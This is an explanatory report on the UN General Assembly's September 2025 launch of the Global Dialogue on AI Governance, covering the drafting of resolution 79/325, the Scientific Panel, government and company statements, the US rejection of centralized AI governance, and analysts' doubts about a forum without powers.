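# The launch of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025

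## What the General Assembly had decided before the launch

The UN General Assembly launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 25 September 2025, while heads of state were in New York for the opening of its yearly session. The Global Dialogue is an annual forum of up to two days in which all 193 UN member states can discuss how to govern artificial intelligence (AI), alongside companies, scientists and civil society. The forum cannot make rules. The Assembly had set its format on 26 August in resolution 79/325, which also created a companion body of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel).

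*UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* (IISD, 2025) traces both bodies to the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which the UN Secretary-General set up in 2023. The advisory body had 39 members from 33 countries and released its final report on 19 September 2024 (United Nations, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals*, 2024).

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN AI Advisory Body's report, compared the membership of seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN, and the resulting count became its best-known figure among diplomats. Seven countries were parties to all seven initiatives, while 118, mostly in the global South, were parties to none. The sample left out the UN's own texts, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, so the 118 countries were absent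 from these smaller groupings but not from every international agreement on AI.

One of the advisory body's seven recommendations was a policy dialogue, held twice a year on the margins of existing UN meetings. Governments would use it to share good practice, promote common understandings, discuss the reports of a scientific panel and, if they wished, tell each other about serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their agencies. The model was climate policy, where a panel of scientists reports on the evidence and a separate conference of states debates what to do. The Assembly later kept most of this proposal, but reduced the dialogue to one meeting a year and dropped the sharing of incidents.

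States took up the two ideas within days. On 22 September 2024 they adopted the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024) without a vote, along with its annex on digital cooperation, the Global Digital Compact. In paragraph 56 of the Compact, reproduced in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, they promised to establish a scientific panel and to "initiate" a global dialogue. They left decisions about how both would work to later talks.

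### How the Global Dialogue works

Those talks produced the UN General Assembly's four-page resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution says the Global Dialogue involves "Governments and all relevant stakeholders", but does not define a relevant stakeholder or set a procedure for admitting one. Each session consists of a plenary meeting open to both groups, with a high-level segment for governments, a presentation of the Scientific Panel's annual report, and thematic discussions.

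Paragraph 4 lists seven topics:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in capacity, including developing countries' access to AI applications and their skills in high-performance computing;
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
- interoperability, meaning the ability of different countries' AI rules to work together without being identical;
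- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

All seven topics have two stated aims, which are to help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's development targets for 2030) and to close digital divides. No topic names a particular danger, so a delegation that wants to raise, say, the loss of human control over advanced systems would have to do so under "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI or under human oversight. Military AI is off the agenda because the preamble limits the resolution and the activities of both bodies to the non-military domain.

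The sessions alternate between Geneva and New York. The Assembly scheduled the first for July 2026 in Geneva, alongside the AI for Good Global Summit, an event run by the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU). It scheduled the second for 2027 in New York, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. For each session, the President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. The Co-Chairs choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary. States do not negotiate the summary, which reduces its political weight, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out.

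Only paragraph 8 of the resolution provides for governments to agree on anything. It requires the Co-Chairs of the second session to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". Any understandings they reach will feed into a high-level review of the Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which the timeline in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* places in the third quarter of 2027. At that review the Assembly "may" also decide whether the two bodies continue on their present terms. The resolution sets no expiry date for the Global Dialogue and does not guarantee its renewal.

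The Scientific Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees are ineligible, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel's main product is an annual report that draws together existing research and is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel cannot require companies to provide data or access to their models.

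The two bodies have little funding. The Secretary-General must support them "within existing resources and mandates", and travel for delegates from developing countries depends on voluntary contributions, which donors must make public. The meeting transcript, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), records that just before adoption a Secretariat official read out an estimate of $12,800 for 2025 and $60,000 to $100,000 a year after that. The estimate excluded travel, as well as several new activities that the Secretariat could not cost until the timing, location and format of the two bodies' meetings were settled. The official added that the UN's ability to carry out the mandate at all would depend on its having enough cash.

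These provisions allow for speeches, a yearly scientific report, a yearly summary by two ambassadors and, once, a set of common understandings. The verbs in paragraph 4 are "discuss", "share" and "facilitate". Nothing in the text authorises anyone to draft a treaty, set a technical standard, inspect a laboratory or penalise a government or a company. A founding text is the best evidence of a forum's powers and procedure, but poor evidence of how it will be used. Ministers may stay away from a forum with a broad mandate, and governments may settle a good deal informally at one with almost none. Nobody could have told from resolution 79/325 in August 2025 which of these the Global Dialogue would become.

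### What changed in eight months of drafting

In November 2024 the Assembly's President, Philémon Yang, asked two ambassadors, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain, to lead the talks (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel*, 2025). These co-facilitators held the first consultation on 17 January 2025 and issued their last draft on 17 July. Governments held the talks among themselves, apart from two sessions for outside groups on 18 February and 2 April, which are listed in the official timetable, the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. Each of these two sessions lasted a couple of hours, according to Rahimi-Midani (2025) in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*.

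Negotiators went back and forth most over who would pick the experts and what the Global Dialogue would produce. The starting point was the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), in which the co-facilitators already described the outputs as "non-binding". The best guides to the next two versions are *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), both from CADE, a civil-society project that followed the talks.

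| Version (2025) | Who picks the experts | What comes out of the Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | A selection committee, after open nominations | "Non-binding outputs" |
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20; the Assembly elects 40 advisers | Co-Chairs' summary |
| Rev 1, 15 May | A committee of 20, half from states and half from the Secretary-General | Summary, and a declaration for the Assembly to adopt when the forum meets in New York |
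| Rev 2, 4 June | The Secretary-General recommends 40; the Assembly appoints | Summary, and a chapter on AI in the review of the Compact |
| Rev 3, 24 June | As in Rev 2, with at most two per nationality | Summary, and a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Rev 4, 17 July | As in Rev 2, with at most two per affiliation | Summary, and a negotiated declaration of common understandings |
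| Resolution, 26 August | As in Rev 2, with at most two per nationality or affiliation | Summary, and consultations to agree on common understandings |

The right-hand column shows how paragraph 8 changed. Rev 3 would have committed the Assembly to a resolution of its own on AI governance, and CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) records that this proved contentious. In Rev 4 the co-facilitators reduced the resolution to a declaration, which would still be the product of "negotiations" and which companies and civil society could endorse. They then put Rev 4 under a silence procedure, in which a text goes through unless a delegation objects before a deadline, here 1 p.m. the next day (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025). Some delegation evidently objected, because the text the Assembly adopted in late August had no declaration and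 replaced "negotiations" with "consultations". For diplomats this is a loss, because others can quote a declaration back at a government, whereas an understanding that emerges from consultations may never take a form that anyone has to sign.

The military exclusion, by contrast, grew with each version. The June 2024 draft of the Compact, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), set out what states would do on digital technology without any such limit. The words "in the non-military domain" first appear in the next draft, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3 silence procedure* (2024). A year later the co-facilitators used the phrase in Rev 2 of the AI resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, but only to describe the Compact. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) already treated it as a limit on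 the two new bodies and warned that dual-use systems, those with both civilian and military applications, might escape scrutiny. A week later, Rev 3 excluded military AI from the resolution itself. Rev 4 extended the limit to the activities of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and it stayed there.

Developing countries won some changes to the list of topics. The Group of 77 and China, their main negotiating bloc at the UN, had told the co-facilitators in June that it could not support Rev 2, in which the item on capacity was just two words, "capacity gaps". Rev 3 had the longer version, covering access to applications and high-performance computing, and a new seventh topic on open-source AI. The bloc was less successful on institutions. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes that Rev 2 omitted the standing Plenary on AI that had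 been in Rev 1. The Plenary, a subsidiary of the Assembly, would have met twice a year and elected half of the appointment committee.

### What states put on record on 26 August

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which means that no state asked for one. Rahimi-Midani slightly overstated the agreement by taking this to mean that all 193 member states had reached consensus. Argentina, which had already rejected the Pact for the Future, dissociated itself from the whole resolution minutes after its adoption, and several governments that joined the consensus said in their explanations of position what they disliked.

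Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, warned that the bloc's flexibility in the talks did not mean it was willing to compromise on its priorities, the first of which was capacity-building (Group of 77, 2025). The bloc had also pressed for a meaningful role in nominations, "a clear outcome for the dialogue" and continuity for both bodies. Iran's delegate was blunter, regretting that the co-facilitators had largely disregarded the bloc's demands, including a negotiated outcome from the Global Dialogue every two years and fellowships for developing countries. The delegate also insisted that the choice of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of member states".

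Denmark, speaking for the European Union, wanted nearly the opposite. The EU's priorities had been the scientific independence of the panel and a real role for non-governmental participants in the Global Dialogue. The delegate said that the talks had been "tougher than expected" and that the EU was not entirely satisfied. The United Kingdom said that the cap of two members per nationality was only meant to ensure geographic balance and did not entitle any government to choose a member. Iran and the United Kingdom had therefore accepted the same paragraph with incompatible understandings of who chooses the scientists. Russia was satisfied, and stressed that military uses of AI belonged in existing forums such as the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons.

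The American remarks on AI appear in an unofficial UN transcript produced by speech-recognition software. The UN's press summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, covers only the Iraqi and Danish remarks on the subject. According to the transcript, the US delegate thanked Costa Rica and Spain for "ably steering this text to consensus" and then rejected attempts by global bodies "to assert undue influence over AI governance". The United States regarded the panel as a non-binding scientific process. The delegate also said that agreeing on common understandings through consultations among governments was unnecessary for the Global Dialogue and would not suit a forum for open and frank discussion.

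The United States formally dissociated itself from the references to the Sustainable Development Goals in paragraph 4 and to gender in paragraphs 1 and 3. It did not dissociate itself from the creation of either body or from paragraph 8, though it had just called that paragraph's purpose unnecessary. It could have asked for a vote but chose not to. Later that morning, it asked for a vote on a routine text about UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States and lost 114 to 1.

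## What was said at the launch meeting

The launch meeting took place in the Trusteeship Council Chamber at UN headquarters in New York, from 3 to 6 p.m. The organisers set aside 45 minutes for seven opening speakers, a little over two hours for a plenary and ten minutes for a closing summary, according to the programme in the United Nations' *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the plenary, each state had three minutes and each group of states had five, after which the microphone would cut off automatically. Speakers from outside government were to take their turns among the states. The plenary had time for at most about 40 three-minute speeches, so most of the 193 member states could not have spoken for themselves.

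The organisers posed four questions, about the main international risks and opportunities, about arrangements that could speed up innovation while closing divides and protecting human rights, about keeping pace with the technology, and about using outside expertise to fill gaps in officials' knowledge. They also asked for a written copy of each speech at least two hours before delivery, for the interpreters. Because the speeches were written in advance, speakers could do little to answer one another, and they did no more than occasionally acknowledge an earlier speaker. Outside groups had to register by 17 September, and the organisers would choose speakers from those who had asked to speak. Resolution 79/325 sets no procedure for admitting such groups, so this was an early example of how the UN might do it.

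The organisers' programme listed Lana Nusseibeh, a minister of state, as the speaker for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but Al Jundi's *UAE champions responsible, inclusive AI governance during landmark launch* reports that the foreign trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, spoke instead. The programme gave no names for the plenary. Chow's *The UN's AI warnings grow louder* (2025), which drew on a colleague's reporting from UN headquarters, lists among the speakers the Nigerian minister Bosun Tijani, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a New York think tank. The economist Daron Acemoglu also took part, according to MIT News.

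### The Secretary-General and the Assembly's President

Secretary-General António Guterres gave the fullest account of what the UN itself hoped for in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*. He described a global system for AI resting on three pillars: policy, science and capacity.

The policy pillar was the Global Dialogue, which he called "the world's principal venue for collective focus on this transformative technology". He gave it three goals:

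- to help make AI safe and trustworthy, with proper oversight and a basis in human rights and international law;
- to promote interoperability between countries' rules;
- to encourage open innovation, including open-source tools and shared resources that everyone can use.

These goals condense the seven topics in the resolution, but with a different emphasis on interoperability. Guterres explained it as "aligning rules, reducing barriers and boosting economic cooperation". Aligning rules is much more ambitious than helping different rules work together. He added that the Global Dialogue would complement the work of regional organisations, the G7 and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and would provide a stable forum for coordination.

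On science, Guterres opened the call for Scientific Panel candidates from "all regions and disciplines". He expected the panel to be "the world's early-warning system and evidence engine" and to put policymakers everywhere on a more equal footing. This description is generous, since the panel's main task is to synthesize existing research once a year.

The capacity pillar was the least developed. Guterres had recently submitted a report on ways to pay for AI capacity in poorer countries. Its options included philanthropic money, loans on easy terms, credits for computing time, shared regional centres and fellowships. He said he would "soon" begin consulting member states, potential funders and partners on a Global Fund for AI Capacity Development. He did not mention a sum, a donor or a date.

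Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's President, chaired the meeting and spoke first. In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* (Baerbock, 2025), she said that AI helps detect cancer, forecast rain and guide rescuers, but also leads to biased hiring, fake images and deepfake pornography. She said that 99 per cent of the targets of deepfake pornography are women. She also cited AI tools the UN already uses, such as a World Food Programme map that predicts hunger risk in over 90 countries. She then set out three challenges.

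The first challenge Baerbock raised was concentration. She said that a handful of companies control nearly half of global research and that only a few nations host the data centres AI runs on, which leaves most of the world "on the sidelines". The second was governance, which had to be both "fast enough and fair enough" to keep up with the technology. The third was sustainability, because AI's energy use could worsen climate change unless clean power meets the demand. Resolution 79/325 does not list companies' market power or energy use as separate topics. A delegation could raise them under AI's economic implications or the Sustainable Development Goals, but the Co-Chairs are not obliged to give them time.

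Guterres and Baerbock both overstated how new the Global Digital Compact was. Guterres called it the first universal agreement on AI governance, and Baerbock called it the world's first common agreement on the subject. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions came before it. The new element was a regular meeting where every state could discuss AI governance.

### What governments wanted from it

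Chow reported that most speakers made much the same calls to bridge gaps, build capacity, share benefits and consult everyone with a stake. Governments differed on the details, including how important a role they wanted the UN to have.

China went furthest in supporting a role for the UN. Ma Zhaoxu, its executive vice foreign minister, backed the UN as "the main channel in global AI governance". Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, also looked forward to gradually building a global governance framework and a set of standards with broad consensus behind them. Resolution 79/325 gives the Global Dialogue no authority to produce either. The European Union was more reserved. Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, spoke for all its members. Braže (2025), in *Statement on behalf of the European Union and its Member States*, called the UN "an appropriate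 forum" for dealing with the effects of new technologies. The EU offered to share its experience with its own AI Act, and wanted the Global Dialogue to hold "tailored exchanges" that would make some progress each year.

Japan also had a process to build on. In *Statement by H.E. Mr. AKAHORI Takeshi, Senior Deputy Minister for Foreign Affairs*, Akahori (2025) recalled the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched in 2023 and which led to international guiding principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI systems. A government that already has its own rules or process has less reason to want the UN at the centre of AI governance and more reason to want others to copy its model.

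Spain and Costa Rica, whose ambassadors had led the negotiations, both compared AI with nuclear power. In remarks published in UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want*, Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, said that the UN's founders had faced the challenge of "taming the atom" and that this generation had a similar responsibility. UNifeed's *UNGA80 / AI Governance Global Dialogue* (2025) quotes his promise that every member state would take part "regardless of their size or level of development".

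Spain's prime minister made a more specific comparison, to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In *Intervención del Presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez, en el evento Diálogo Global*, Sánchez (2025) recalled that the UN had promoted the agency in 1957 and said that no country had used nuclear weapons against another since. The comparison overstates the Global Dialogue's powers, because the Dialogue has nothing like the agency's inspectors. It is also weaker evidence than Sánchez implied, because no country had used nuclear weapons in the 12 years between the end of the Second World War and the agency's creation either. Sánchez added that international governance of AI had no precedents, although Japan's statement at the same meeting described one.

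His speech otherwise covered the widest range of risks that afternoon: lost jobs, wider gaps between countries, disinformation, mass surveillance, cyberattacks, energy use and autonomous weapons. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, reported that the gathering did not consider AI's military dimensions. This is broadly right but slightly too strong, since Sánchez raised autonomous weapons and Kak mentioned AI on the battlefield, despite the resolution's military exclusion.

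#### Money and technology

Almost everyone wanted to narrow the AI divide, the gap between countries in computing power, data, skills and say over AI. The Group of 77 and China had the longest list of demands. Iraq, speaking for the bloc, asked for affordable and sustainable financing, technology transfer, fair access to data and more cooperation among developing countries, all to achieve "technological autonomy". The bloc also wanted "practical, actionable and implementable outcomes" from the Global Dialogue. It had already largely lost this point in the negotiations, since a summary by two Co-Chairs leaves little to implement.

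The bloc and Singapore both welcomed the Secretary-General's report on financing. In *Intervention by Minister Josephine Teo at the High-Level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*, Teo (2025) described the report's options as "voluntary", a word that Iraq did not use. The difference matters for the proposed fund because developing countries cannot plan around contributions that donors are free to stop. Teo also announced a Singapore Digital Gateway, through which other countries would be able to use Singapore's frameworks, guides and publicly available digital tools.

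China presented itself as a source of help for the Global South. Ma listed training programmes, a capacity-building plan from September 2024 and an "AI Plus" cooperation initiative that was two days old. He also promoted the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed in July, and said he hoped that it and the Global Dialogue would reinforce each other. It is not obvious that they would, because Ma said both were meant to spread the benefits of AI and bridge the AI divide, but WAICO would be a Chinese initiative and the Global Dialogue belongs to the whole Assembly. A small foreign ministry with one official working on AI may have to choose between them.

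The organisers had asked Bhutan, the UAE and China for concrete examples of AI producing growth in the Global South. Bhutan and the UAE presented a joint project, AI for Development. Al Zeyoudi, who spoke alongside Bhutan's prime minister, Tshering Tobgay, said it had already led to solutions in fields such as farming, healthcare, finance and education. The evidence for this is thin, because Al Jundi's article gives no figures and shares its wording with Aletihad's *UAE champions responsible, inclusive AI governance during landmark AI Global Dialogue* (2025). Aletihad's article credits the Emirati state news agency, so the two amount to a single official account.

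Spain had made a voluntary contribution of €3 million "to turn the proposals into action", in the translation in La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez supports the UN's push for multilateral governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That is at least 30 times the UN Secretariat's highest estimate of the two new bodies' annual cost, excluding travel and the activities it could not yet price. Sánchez did not say how much of the money would go to these bodies. He also highlighted a UN "AI for Humanity Lab" in Valencia and offered to host the Scientific Panel's first meeting.

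None of these statements were binding. The programme had no item for a decision, and a minister's speech commits a government only to what its budget and parliament will support. Governments had also announced much of this in other places. Japan, for instance, had promised at a development conference earlier that year to support the training of 30,000 AI professionals in Africa. The speeches are better evidence of what each government wanted to be known for than of what it would do. A government that used one of its three minutes to talk about training programmes or human rights at least told its own diplomats what to push for in Geneva.

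#### The same words for different aims

Governments' priorities differed most clearly on human rights. Guterres, Sánchez and Braže all spoke of rights. China and the Group of 77 did not mention human rights in their statements, though Ma asserted a right of all countries to develop AI. Ma's five principles were sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and real action. Most of these could appear in a European speech, and Braže used some nearly identical phrases, but meant something different by them.

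| Word | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Inclusive" | EU and Singapore: experts, companies and civil society join the discussion | Group of 77 and China: developing countries get access to AI and data |
| "Human-centric" or "people-centered" | EU: AI policy respects individual freedoms and rights | China: all countries share the benefits and develop their own economies |
| "Rule of law" | EU: a principle that goes with democracy and human rights | China: respect for the UN Charter, so that AI does not become a tool of "hegemony" |

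Ma's version of the rule of law included resisting "the overstretching of the national security concept". He had used similar language in the Security Council the day before. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets those earlier remarks as a reference to American export controls.

India used "inclusive" in another sense. The top official at its technology ministry wanted meaningful participation by the Global South and by underrepresented communities, according to Informatics' *India Highlights Inclusive Approach to AI Governance at UN Headquarters* (2025). This is a more demanding standard than a seat for every state, because it includes people whom their own governments may not represent.

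Shared terms like these help 193 governments welcome the same forum, but they also postpone the arguments. If the Co-Chairs reported after a session that participants supported an inclusive and people-centred approach to AI, Latvia and China could both agree without anyone knowing whether each meant protection from surveillance or access to chips.

The Scientific Panel faces a similar problem. Braže said its value lay in a mix of disciplines, and she wanted members who understood AI's legal, social, ethical and cultural effects as well as its technology. Iraq wanted "impartial and evidence-based advice" that would help developing countries become technologically independent. With only 40 seats, the panel may struggle to meet both requests, though they are compatible in principle. If it is strong on law and ethics, it may have few members who can advise a finance ministry on whether to build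 a data centre.

### Companies, researchers and civil society

The United States, which had just rejected global governance of AI, stayed away from the launch, but two of its largest technology companies spoke. CSIS summarises both statements. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called for action on the gaps in capacity between countries and stressed the role of private investment in building AI infrastructure. Meta also wanted governments and companies to work together, and it encouraged other countries to follow the example of America's AI Action Plan, the White House strategy from July.

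At a separate event around the same Assembly session, Smith also said that AI would either help to close the world's great economic divide or "make it wider", as quoted in GZERO Media's *The AI divide*. Developing countries make much the same argument. But Microsoft sells the infrastructure in question and would own what it builds with private investment. The Group of 77 had asked for technology transfer and autonomy, which suggests it wanted countries to have more control themselves.

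Kak (2025), in *AI Now Co-ED Amba Kak Gives Remarks Before the UN General Assembly*, addressed this difference. She supported wider access to computing and other inputs, but argued that the industry's "scale-at-all-costs" approach was concentrating power in a handful of companies. The supply chain spans the world, from rare earth mines to data labellers, but most of the wealth goes to a few firms. She proposed public investment in other ways of developing AI, redistributive taxes and internationally coordinated action to stop dominant companies from shutting out competitors. No government statement went as far, although Baerbock had named the same problem about two hours earlier.

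Kak also made the most practical case for the Scientific Panel. She argued that AI companies have spent enormous sums without a clear path to profit and are rushing to reach the market first, so they have a strong incentive to exaggerate benefits and play down risks. "We can't rely on companies grading their own homework," she said, or on letting them choose the measures they are judged by. Hospitals, schools and armies are already adopting these systems and need independent evidence. Her argument for the panel is persuasive, but it also exposes the panel's main weakness. Experts who summarise published research without access to companies' models or data still depend partly on what the companies choose to publish.

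Kak ended with a caution about sovereignty, which Ma had put first among his principles. He meant that every state should have an equal part in AI's development and governance. Kak did not want governments to define sovereignty narrowly as a matter of geopolitical security, or to use it as cover for subsidising favoured companies at home. A government can gain a stronger voice at the UN without benefiting its citizens, and she wanted national AI strategies to address citizens' most urgent social and economic problems.

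Acemoglu said that the pursuit of AI was concentrating on automation, "sidelining and displacing workers", in a New York Times report that MIT News quotes. *Countries Consider A.I.'s Dangers and Benefits at U.N* (2025), from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, outlines his argument that this emphasis could increase inequality. Most governments at the launch treated inequality as a matter of who has access to AI. If Acemoglu is right, workers could lose out even in countries that gain access.

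The organisers had scheduled Joon Baek of Youth for Privacy to sum up the afternoon in the last ten minutes. CADE's *UN launches Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that a youth delegate closed the meeting by stressing that the day's decisions would directly affect younger generations.

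## How the United States, analysts and campaigners reacted

On 24 September, the day before the launch, the UN Security Council debated AI and international security, with South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, in the chair. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control of AI.

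The automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), records Kratsios's reasons. He argued that broad overregulation encourages centralization, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He preferred to rely on the sovereignty of nations, and he dismissed concerns about social equity, climate catastrophe and "so-called existential risk" (the danger that AI could destroy humanity) as ideological fixations. He also wanted American AI to become the global standard, and promoted a programme to export complete packages of American technology that allies could use to build their own systems.

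Much of this came from America's AI Action Plan of July. The plan, as quoted by CSIS, complains that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them. One of the plan's stated goals was to counter that influence. A government could do so by leading international bodies, but Kratsios wanted to reduce their role. Given the plan's goal, his approach had an obvious drawback, because it left China as the leading AI power at the launch.

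Accounts of what Kratsios rejected differ by one word. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, published on 27 September, quotes him as rejecting "centralized control and global governance of AI", which would cover global governance of any kind. The transcript and the UN's press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, have "centralized control in global governance", which leaves room for looser arrangements. Neither is an official record, so they cannot settle the matter. The narrower version fits better with the State Department's statement to NBC News that week that American policy was to advocate for approaches to international AI governance that promoted innovation, reflected American values and countered authoritarian influence.

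The speech was still a change from earlier American policy. According to CSIS, earlier administrations had supported the OECD's AI principles in 2019, during the first Trump administration, and an American-led General Assembly resolution in 2024, among other measures. But American doubts about new UN bodies predated the second Trump administration. *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) reported on a confidential American paper that questioned the need for them.

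### Trump's proposal and the UN's reply

Trump sounded warmer than Kratsios about the UN's role. On 23 September he told the General Assembly that the White House would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspectors. He hoped that the UN could play "a constructive role". The two speeches are technically compatible, since Trump wanted to use AI to police a treaty and Kratsios objected to international bodies policing AI. But other countries would trust such a system only if they had some say in how it worked and who ran it, which would be a limited form of international AI governance. Yoshua Bengio, who briefed the Council on 24 September, instead wanted technology to verify that countries were keeping to agreements about AI.

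Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, told NBC News that it was "a misrepresentation" to say the UN was getting into regulating AI. He said regulation would stay with sovereign states, while the UN would provide platforms for cooperation. That accurately describes resolution 79/325. But the Americans had some grounds for suspicion. Earlier in the Council debate, Guterres had called for "coherent global regulatory frameworks", partly with military AI in mind, and Panama's foreign minister had said the world urgently needed such a framework for developing and deploying AI. Kratsios was objecting to hopes like these, which went beyond what the UN had set up.

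NBC News also placed the speech by China's Ma Zhaoxu immediately after Kratsios's, which makes it look like a rebuttal, but the United Nations transcript shows that Ma spoke just before him. Ma opposed "unilateralism and protectionism", supported a central role for the UN and welcomed the Global Dialogue. Kratsios did not mention China or the Global Dialogue by name in his speech. The closest to a direct reply to Kratsios was Sánchez's defence of the UN at the launch the next day. In February 2026, Kratsios criticised the forum for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", New India Abroad reported.

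American commentators disagreed about the speech. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* welcomed the message that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, though resolution 79/325 gives the UN no power to do so. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* was hostile to the speech. Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*, published five days after the launch, raised the more practical worry that the United States might not be party to any global agreement on how to deal with an AI disaster. It added that American companies working abroad would have to follow other countries' rules in any case. Renan Araujo of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, told NBC News that nobody wanted a burdensome bureaucracy and that the United States had succeeded in starting smaller coalitions. He also expected AI's problems to cross borders more often as the technology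 improved.

### Would a forum without powers change much?

Analysts sympathetic to the UN also had doubts. They pointed out that the Global Dialogue cannot enforce anything, has uncertain funding, lacks American support, meets once a year and excludes military AI. Mishra and Manger's *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2025) appeared two weeks before the launch, Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) appeared a week before it, and CSIS published its assessment afterwards. All three came out months before the first full session, so they are evidence of specialists' expectations rather than the forum's effects.

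The sceptics are right about the facts on enforcement. Chatham House called the two new bodies a "symbolic triumph" but expected them to be "mostly powerless". It still hoped that they would produce new norms, which can be powerful without being binding. Gill had told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2023), that UN commitments create "a kind of compliance pressure" on those who sign up to them. But a Co-Chairs' summary doesn't commit governments to anything, so it gives no one grounds to press them to comply. The common understandings planned for 2027 are a better opportunity to create that pressure. Mishra and Manger suggested that the forum and binding agreements such as the Council of Europe's AI treaty could also reinforce each other.

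The funding problem concerns both the amount of money and who provides it. Mishra and Manger noted that the UN was making significant cuts to its workforce, and that the office supporting both new bodies had only a few secure posts and relied heavily on voluntary contributions. Chatham House said some of that money could come from technology companies, and reported concerns about the bodies' independence. The forum is unlikely to close for lack of money, because a two-day meeting is cheap and Spain's contribution alone was many times the Secretariat's partial estimate of the yearly cost. But a few donors could become important to it, and Mishra and Manger wanted clear rules for vetting them. Helping poorer countries build AI capacity is much harder to fund, because it needs far larger sums and the proposed global fund had no announced donors.

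CSIS concluded that the absence of the United States substantially reduced the forum's near-term relevance, because global governance is difficult without the country that leads in the technology. But organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for international limits on AI, point out that middle powers have made binding treaties without the largest military powers, as they did with landmines in 1997. The comparison is limited, because a country that gives up landmines changes how its own army fights, while a country with no advanced AI industry has little to give up.

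In PBS News' *Day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested that governments could make developers prove that their systems were safe "as a condition of market access". If enough large markets did this, American companies would have to comply whatever the US government thought of the UN. Microsoft and Meta saw some value in attending the launch without their government.

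The forum's pace is also a serious weakness. Mishra and Manger called the wait until the first session in 2026 "an eternity in AI timelines". Bengio told the Security Council that some AI systems might surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten. A yearly forum would meet only five to ten times in that period. Mishra and Manger argued that the G7, the G20 and regional organisations could fill the gap and feed their work into the UN's. This might be enough for a slow problem such as incompatible national rules, but it would not help much in an emergency. Chatham House questioned whether the new bodies could raise the alarm about a looming catastrophe or broker the cooperation needed to stop it. The Assembly had already dropped the closest proposal to this, which was to share information about serious AI incidents.

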